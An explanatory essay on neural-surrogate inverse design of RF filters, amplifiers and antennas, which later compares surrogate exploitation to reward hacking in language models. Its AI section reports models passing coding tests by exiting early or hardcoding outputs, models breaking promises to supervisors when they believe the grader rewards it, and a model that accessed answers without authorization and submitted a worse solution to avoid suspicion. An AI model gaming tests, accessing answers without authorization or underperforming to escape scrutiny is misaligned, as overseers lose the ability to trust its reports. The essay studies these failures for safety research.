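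The built filter passed frequencies up to 7 gigahertz with a loss below 0.36 dB and suppressed those above 9.5 gigahertz by more than 20 dB. Zhou and colleagues report excellent agreement between the simulated and measured responses, but give no figure for the difference. They also scanned the electric field above the filter and found that, at frequencies the filter passes, the field followed a continuous path of metal from input to output, much as in an ordinary transmission line. At higher frequencies, standing waves formed and the field stayed near the input, so the strange-looking layout seems to work by fairly familiar means.

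Several of the same researchers used this approach for a Doherty amplifier, in which a second amplifier assists the main one at high power. In *Deep Learning-Driven Inverse Design of Doherty Power Amplifiers Using Pixelated Combiners* (Zhou, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a genetic algorithm designed the metal network that joins the two outputs, using a surrogate trained on about 75,000 simulated layouts. When the team rechecked the design in the solver, they found minor discrepancies. They then built two amplifiers with different layouts. Each delivered about 26 watts, with a peak efficiency between 71 and 77 percent. Simulation and measurement agreed well for weak signals, but the paper gives only measured values for efficiency.

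*End-to-End Neural Modeling of EM Response and Design Performance* (2026) cites further measured amplifiers on 22-nanometre chips. These successes show that both errors can be small enough in practice. They do not show how often such designs fail, because researchers are more likely to publish a working amplifier than a failed one.

### Why the average test error can mislead

Suppose a network predicts how strongly a filter blocks an unwanted signal. For 99 percent of random layouts, its errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 dB. The other 1 percent are of an unusual type that is rare in the training data, and their errors have a standard deviation of 5 dB. On a random test set, the average absolute error is 0.43 dB. Without the unusual layouts it would be 0.40 dB, so they barely change the test result.

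Suppose a search uses the learned approximation to score 10,000 layouts that all block the signal by 20 dB according to the solver. The highest prediction will be about 21.9 dB among the 9,900 ordinary layouts and about 32.5 dB among the 100 unusual ones. The search will therefore pick an unusual layout whose prediction is about 12.5 dB too high, almost 30 times the average test error.

Real training sets have a similar imbalance, because good designs are rare among random ones. In *Machine Learning Assisted Inverse Design of Pixelated mmWave Patch Antennas*, Claussen and Ho (2026) cite earlier work in which only 12.6 percent of more than 150,000 random layouts had a usable resonance, a frequency at which the antenna accepts most of the incoming power. Their own network had an average error of 1.55 dB over the whole band, but 5.74 dB for the depth of the resonance, the part of the response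 that matters most to the search.

*HFORD* (2026), on components for millimetre-wave chips, uses "optimization illusion" to describe a design that meets its targets in the network's predictions but fails in the solver, even though the network predicts held-out data well. *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026), a theoretical analysis, identifies the mismatch between the training data and near-optimal designs as the main source of error in such searches. It finds that the search is fundamentally unreliable if the best designs lie too far from the data.

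Average accuracy still matters. In *MOTIF-RF*, He, Xu and colleagues (2025) used an evolutionary algorithm to design on-chip transformers, which are pairs of magnetically coupled coils. The design chosen using a network with an average error of about 0.04 failed in the solver, while the one chosen using a network with an error of about 0.01 succeeded. Their transformers follow fixed templates with a limited set of dimensions, so the training data probably cover the possible designs much better than random pixel layouts cover the possible pixel designs.

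### Penalizing uncertain predictions

One remedy is to subtract a penalty where the network is likely to be wrong:

adjusted score = N − cσ,

where σ is the estimated standard deviation of the error and c sets the strength of the penalty. In the example above, c = 2 takes 1 dB off the ordinary layouts and 10 dB off the unusual ones. An unusual layout would still win about three times in four. With c = 3, this falls to about one time in ten. The calculation assumes that the designer knows σ, which is hardest to estimate where data are sparse.

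Rather and colleagues scored each candidate with four versions of their network, each with different parts randomly switched off. When they checked four final antennas in a full-wave solver, the predicted depth of the resonance was off by 0.18, 0.44, 1.4 and 5.5 dB. All four antennas met the target of reflecting at most 10 percent of the power. This is encouraging, but without a comparison search that used a single version, we can't tell whether using four helped. Versions trained on the same data can also make the same error.

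Another method trains the network to underestimate unfamiliar designs. The review *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2025) explains that the training program searches for designs the network may overrate and penalizes high predictions for them. *Incorporating Surrogate Gradient Norm to Improve Offline Optimization Techniques* (2025) notes that one version of this method looks only at designs reached in the first few steps of a search, which leaves much of the unfamiliar region uncorrected.

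A cruder option is to forbid unfamiliar designs. In *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design* (2025), the optimizer rejects any wing too far from its 20 nearest neighbours in the training data. This also rules out good designs that are unlike earlier ones.

### Rechecking and retraining

*Simulator-Refined Diffusion for Radio-Frequency Inverse Design* (Liang, Frei and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for going back to the solver. The researchers trained their surrogate on about 1.26 million simulated circuit boards. For 250 target responses, they generated layouts with another neural network and tried different ways of editing them. The table gives the average mismatch between the target responses and the final layouts' responses in the solver.

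| Source of the edits | Who or what chose among them | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| No edits | – | 0.322 |
| Random | Surrogate | 0.326 |
| Random | Solver | 0.282 |
| Surrogate | Surrogate | 0.287 |
| Surrogate, with random edits as a fallback | Solver | 0.261 |

Using the surrogate to choose among random edits left the layouts slightly worse than making no edits. Using the solver to choose among the same kind of edits gave much better results. The surrogate was more useful for suggesting where to search, and the best result in the table came from using the solver to choose among those suggestions. This took seven solver runs per layout, including the final check.

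Staged evaluation applies the same idea to a whole search, using a fast model for the many early candidates and an accurate one for the best of them. *Multi-Label Classification with Constrained Search for Inverse Design* (2026) describes a search for the settings of a switchable-pixel antenna. The surrogate scored 50,000 settings in 2.2 minutes, and the solver then checked the best ten in about 35 minutes. A comparison search that used the solver at every step took 253 hours for 22 target frequencies, or about 11.5 hours each.

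For Alpha-RF, checking the top 20 candidates for each filter with the solver would have taken about 80 minutes and might have found better versions of filters 1 and 6. But if the network's predictions were wrong in the same way for all 20, the solver would only have shown that none was satisfactory.

In that case, the designer can add the rejected designs and their solver results to the training data, retrain the network and search again. *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors* (2025) reports doing this. The researchers trained the first network on a million random designs and used it to search for a million more. They simulated the new designs and added them to the training set, and the retrained network led to better designs. A million simulations at Alpha-RF's 4 minutes each would take more than seven years on one machine, so circuit designers would have to retrain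 on far fewer.

Rather and colleagues improved their training data before the search began. They simulated about 6,000 random antennas, 40 percent of which had a usable resonance, and trained a simple classifier to recognize promising layouts. The classifier then selected 4,000 more antennas, and judging by the totals they report, about 70 percent of these had a usable resonance.

All these checks require running the solver itself. *CktGen* (Hou, Fan and colleagues, 2024), which generates analog circuits, uses a surrogate both to predict the performance score that guides the search and to judge whether each circuit meets its specification. The surrogate may repeat an error from the search when it judges the circuit, so a circuit that passes still needs a SPICE simulation.

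### Errors inherited from the solver

Retraining reduces D but leaves E unchanged. The network learns to reproduce the solver's output, so even a perfect network would copy the solver's mistakes. A network trained on NEC-4 results for Yagis with misaligned segments would learn the false gain of more than 1 dB that Cebik found. Rechecking the winning design with the same NEC-4 model would reproduce the false gain.

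A fast network can make solver errors more likely to affect the result. In the pixel-antenna study, the surrogate scored 50,000 settings per target, while the solver-guided search had time for only about 200. The larger search has more chances to reach a design that the solver overrates, provided the network has learned that error. The network may miss an error confined to a few very specific shapes, because such shapes would rarely appear in its training data.

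A second solver can expose some of these errors, but the final test is a measurement. Liang and colleagues caution that their method is still subject to simulation error, despite its repeated solver checks, and is not enough to validate a design for fabrication.

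## What these cases do and do not show about AI systems trained on proxies

AI developers face a problem much like the antenna designer's. They want a language model to give useful and honest answers, but no program can score usefulness or honesty directly, so they train the model on a proxy, such as a prediction of how people would rate each answer. In reinforcement learning, this score is the reward, and training makes highly rewarded behavior more common. AI safety researchers have long used evolved circuits to illustrate reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing what the developers wanted.

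### The circuit that became a radio

The philosopher Nick Bostrom alluded to the best-known example in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, according to How We Get To Next's *Animals vs Robots*. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes it in half a sentence, saying that a circuit meant to keep time instead developed into a radio that picked up regular emissions from a nearby PC.

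The original experiment used no simulator. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, describe a board on which a computer could connect ten real transistors in different ways. The goal was a circuit that oscillated at 25 kilohertz without capacitors. For signals above 60 hertz, the score was

a + k (f_min / f_max) (f_target − |f_target − f|),

where a is the strength of the output, f its average frequency, f_min and f_max the lowest and highest of 20 frequency readings, and k a constant. The term a rewards any strong signal, even noise. Layzell included it on purpose, because random transistor circuits almost never oscillate and the search needed something to improve at the start.

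Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1 percent of the target frequency. Some other circuits amplified radio signals from computers in the laboratory, which scored well because the signals were steady enough over the 2-millisecond measurement. On an oscilloscope, these circuits' output was weak and fluctuated rapidly in frequency. The short retellings omit the successful runs and the deliberate reward for noise, which makes the search look less successful and the outcome more mysterious than they were.

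### The disconnected logic gate

Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, keeps a list of examples of specification gaming. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behavior that satisfies the literal wording of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. One copy of the list, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has 62 entries. The only circuits in it are the radio and a chip that Adrian Thompson evolved at the University of Sussex, and it includes no antennas.

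Thompson's circuit had to distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz one, using 100 cells of a reconfigurable chip and no clock. The entry says the circuit needed a disconnected logic gate to work. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* gives a slightly different account. Several cells had no path from their outputs to the circuit's output, yet the circuit performed worse when Thompson held those cells' outputs at a constant value. The cell with the largest effect was not fully disconnected, because two active signals passed through it on their way elsewhere.

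Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) also retell this case in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, where it is the only circuit among 32 anecdotes. They attribute the effect to electromagnetic coupling, but Thompson had suggested that only as a possibility, along with interaction through the power supply. They write that the circuit worked only at the laboratory's temperature and exploited peculiarities of one chip. But Thompson found that it worked perfectly over the 10-degree range in which it had evolved. When he moved it to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 percent, but another circuit from the final population came within 0.1 percent of a perfect score there.

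Lehman and colleagues classify the circuit as a valid solution, which seems right because Thompson wanted evolution to use any physical property of the chip, and the circuit did its task. In *Specification gaming examples in AI*, the post that introduced the list, Krakovna reserves the term "specification gaming" for clear hacks that fail to solve the designer's problem. By that standard, Thompson's circuit doesn't belong on the list.

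### Closer parallels in simulated physics

The researchers scored both circuits in hardware, so neither circuit exploited an error in a simulator. Other cases in the collection by Lehman and colleagues are much closer to simulator exploitation. In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. The search almost immediately found solutions with near-perfect scores. These solutions applied forces so large that the number overflowed in the simulator and came out as zero, so the simulator calculated no stress on the aircraft or pilot.

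In another case, physicists supplied a model of the forces between carbon atoms, and a search for low-energy structures placed all the atoms at the same point. After the physicists corrected the model, the search found a result that violated a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

Krakovna's list also includes an agent that exploited a learned simulator, which is comparable to the learned approximations that circuit designers use. The agent was trained inside a neural network's imitation of a video game, and it moved in ways that stopped the simulated monsters from ever firing.

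These anecdotes show that such failures happen, but not how often. Lehman and colleagues chose them from 90 submissions and call the result a "greatest hits" collection. Searches that worked as intended were unlikely to be included.

### The argument and its premises

The argument from evolved designs to AI runs as follows:

1. A simulator is a proxy for performance in the real world, just as a reward is a proxy for what developers want.
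2. A strong search finds designs that the proxy overrates.
3. Designers do not foresee those designs, so they cannot rule them out in advance.
4. Therefore, an AI system trained hard on an imperfect reward will find behavior that the reward overrates.

Simulators and rewards are both proxies. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines a proxy as unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. Almost no proxy meets this standard if a system can choose among all possible random mixtures of behaviors. The only exceptions are proxies that rank every mixture exactly as the true reward does, and cases where either the proxy or the true reward is constant.

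An imperfect proxy can be hackable without leading to a bad final result. Suppose behaviors A, B and C have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and proxy rewards of 0, 2 and 3. The proxy ranks the three correctly. But a system that does C 60 percent of the time and A the rest has an average true reward of 1.2 and an average proxy reward of 1.8. Switching to B every time raises the proxy reward to 2 but lowers the true reward to 1, so the proxy is hackable. A system that fully maximizes the proxy will still choose C, which is also the best behavior.

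The evidence that search exploits simulator errors is mixed. Pitzer's 53-decibel Yagi fits that claim, but chamber tests confirmed several of Linden's antennas and the one that flew on Space Technology 5, even though those searches also used imperfect simulators. Exploitation depends on whether the proxy has large errors that the search can reach and whether the score keeps rewarding them. Without evidence on both points, the conclusion that a trained system "will" exploit its reward is too strong.

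Designers also foresee more than the argument suggests, although it is easier to know where a proxy is weak than to predict how a search will exploit the weakness. Linden knew about supergain, and Layzell knew that his formula rewarded noise, but Layzell did not predict that a circuit would use the board's wiring as an aerial.

### Overoptimizing a learned reward

Evidence from AI itself is a better test of the conclusion. Language-model developers often train a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people will prefer, and then optimize the language model against it. A reward model resembles the surrogate models used for filters, but it approximates human judgement instead of a physics solver. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) cites early language models that failed in the expected way, producing text that the reward model scored very highly but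 human raters scored badly.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect in 2022, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the paper behind the selection formula used earlier. Because human ratings are expensive, they let one large reward model play the human judge and trained smaller reward models on its ratings. They then optimized against the small models and watched the judge's score. It rose at first and later fell, while the small models' scores kept rising. When they simply picked the highest-scoring of many answers, the judge's score followed a curve of the form

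R = d(α − βd),

where α and β are fitted constants and d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones. The true score peaks at d = α/2β. At twice that distance, the whole improvement has disappeared.

This experiment supports the argument more directly than any of the antenna cases, because it varied the strength of optimization and measured the result. But the judge was a model, so the comparison is more like checking an antenna in a second solver than measuring it in a chamber. The language models were also far weaker than those of 2026.

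### Coding tests as a proxy

Much recent training uses automatic tests of computer programs as the reward. A test suite is more like NEC than a reward model is, because it is fixed and anyone can inspect it. It also has faults that a program can exploit. Lehman and colleagues describe an evolutionary program-repair tool that had to fix a faulty sorting routine. The tests checked whether the output was in order, and the winning repair passed them by always returning an empty list.

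Language models can learn very similar tricks. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems whose tests the researchers had deliberately made wrong. A model could pass by ending the program before any test ran, or by recognizing the test inputs and returning the expected outputs. The researchers built this environment to induce reward hacking, so the results reveal little about how common hacking is in ordinary training. They do show that the parallel with evolved programs is close, and that neither kind of exploit requires the system to understand who is testing it or why.

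### Models that act on beliefs about their grader

Unlike an antenna, a language model can also represent its grader, the process that scores its outputs, and adjust its behavior to what it believes the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied this behavior, which they call reward-seeking, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that does it and one that follows its developers' intentions act identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior.

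To separate the two, the researchers took models from an early and a late point in a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training. They trained copies of each model further on one of two sets of artificial documents. One set stated that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task. The table shows how often they broke the promise.

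| Point in training | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the late model's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. Tests of coding style gave similar results. During training, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users or developers, while their responses to conflicts that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that the later models had simply become more responsive to whatever the documents told them.

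Højmark and colleagues also measured two versions of another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b. On average, the unmodified model shifted 33 points toward the grader's supposed preferences, and a version that others had trained to cheat on tests shifted 86 points.

Of the results discussed here, these most strongly support the worry that training on a proxy can change what a model responds to. However, the trend varied between tasks and comes from one training run, and a model without safety training may behave differently from a released product. The researchers also had to implant false beliefs to reveal the behavior.

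Evolved hardware provides no evidence for reward-seeking in this sense. An antenna has no representation of NEC, and its shape is the same whether or not anyone is simulating it. At most, the antenna cases support the simpler claim that selection can favor designs that benefit from errors in a score.

Selection alone can produce behavior that differs between test and use. In one case reported by Lehman and colleagues, Charles Ofria tried to remove programs that had evolved to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment with fixed inputs. The programs evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then copied quickly outside it. They had no beliefs about Ofria or the test and only needed to respond to the inputs.

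### Where the comparison breaks down

Engineers know much more about the faults of an antenna simulator than AI developers know about those of a reward model. The thin-wire approximation fails under known conditions, and the average gain test works because energy is conserved. Developers have no similar law for checking how highly a truthful answer should score. A reward model's errors can occur anywhere in an enormous range of possible texts, and developers may change the model during training.

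A false score from an AI model can also be harder to recognize. Pitzer's search had no way to reduce its impossible gain to a believable figure. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos in which a model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Checks for implausibly good results are much less useful against a system that can anticipate them.

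An AI system may also be able to interfere with how it is scored. An antenna description can cause NEC to give a wrong result, but it can't change NEC's code. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) distinguishes reward gaming, in which a system exploits a reward that is wrong, from reward tampering, in which it interferes with the process that produces the reward. Whether a system can tamper depends more on its access than on its intelligence. For example, one evolved program in Lehman and colleagues' collection deleted the files that held the correct outputs, and the scoring software then gave perfect scores to it and its competitors.

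Other failures occur even with a correct reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) explains that a system can learn a goal that agrees with the intended one during training but differs from it elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues mention a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right. Thompson's circuit is a modest hardware parallel, because its score measured the task correctly but only near room temperature. A better scoring formula would not have prevented such failures, and finding them requires testing under new conditions.

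The consequences of a mistake also differ. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (2019) notes that researchers usually deal with reward hacking by changing the fitness function and running the search again. A failed run in a simulation wastes little more than time, but an AI system that acts in the world can do damage before anyone notices the fault.

### Remedies that carry over

Using several independent evaluators makes sense in both fields. Amodei and colleagues suggest combining several rewards, for example by taking the lowest. Suppose three reward models score a good answer 7, 7 and 6, and a misleading answer 9, 3 and 4. Ranking by the first model's score alone would select the misleading answer, but ranking by the lowest score would select the good one, 6 to 3. The method would fail if all three models had learned the same mistake and scored the misleading answer 9. Amodei and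 colleagues acknowledge this problem, which also limits comparisons between the antenna simulators NEC-2 and NEC-4.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also proposes capping the reward, much as the Space Technology 5 fitness function gave no credit for gain above its target. A cap removes the incentive to pursue extremely high scores, but it does not help when the proxy omits something essential. In the paper's example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no dirt can still earn the maximum reward by closing its eyes.

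In 2025, Zhong and colleagues published ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) explains that the benchmark's tests contradict the written instructions, so an agent can pass them all only by breaking a rule. A perfect score is therefore proof of cheating, just as a gain of 53 decibels from a two-metre Yagi is proof of an error because it exceeds a physical limit. The method catches only agents that cheat on these tasks. Amodei and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable agent could recognize such a trap and avoid it while still cheating in less obvious ways.

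### What can stand in for a measurement

Some AI tasks have an equivalent of a test chamber. A developer can run a program on new inputs, or repair the faulty tests and run them again. *Shallow Beliefs* trained comparison models in a version of its environment with the known loopholes closed, and those models did not learn to hack. But a long research report or a piece of advice may have no outside result to compare it with for months, if ever.

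Careful human review of a small sample is the most obvious substitute. Amodei and colleagues suggest training mostly on signals that are easy to obtain and using a more reliable judgement, which is harder to obtain, on a few cases. This resembles running a slow solver on the best designs from a fast search. But human judgement is also a proxy. In one entry on Krakovna's list, a robot hand learned to move between the camera and an object so that the person judging it thought it had grasped the object.

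The check should also stay out of training. The team behind the TDRS-C antenna optimized the design in its second solver, which made that solver a weaker check. AI developers can make the same mistake by training a model on the test they use to measure its honesty. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against bad behavior may only teach a reward-seeking model what the grader rewards in that setting. Some of their models recognized the experiment as a test and chose the answer they thought an evaluator wanted. This is one reason the researchers implanted beliefs through training rather than stating them in the prompt.

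Records from actual use come closest to a measurement. *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (Sankaralingam, 2026) proposes an AI system that invents chip architectures, evaluates them with increasingly detailed simulations and learns from data that deployed chips send back. Such data can reveal errors that all the simulations share, but only after a company has built and shipped the chip. For an AI system trained on a proxy, the equivalent data may be a record of harm the system has caused.

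Even a measurement on real hardware has to cover enough of the behavior that matters. Layzell scored his circuits on physical transistors, so there was no reality gap between the test and the hardware, but the radios still scored well because each measurement lasted only 2 milliseconds.
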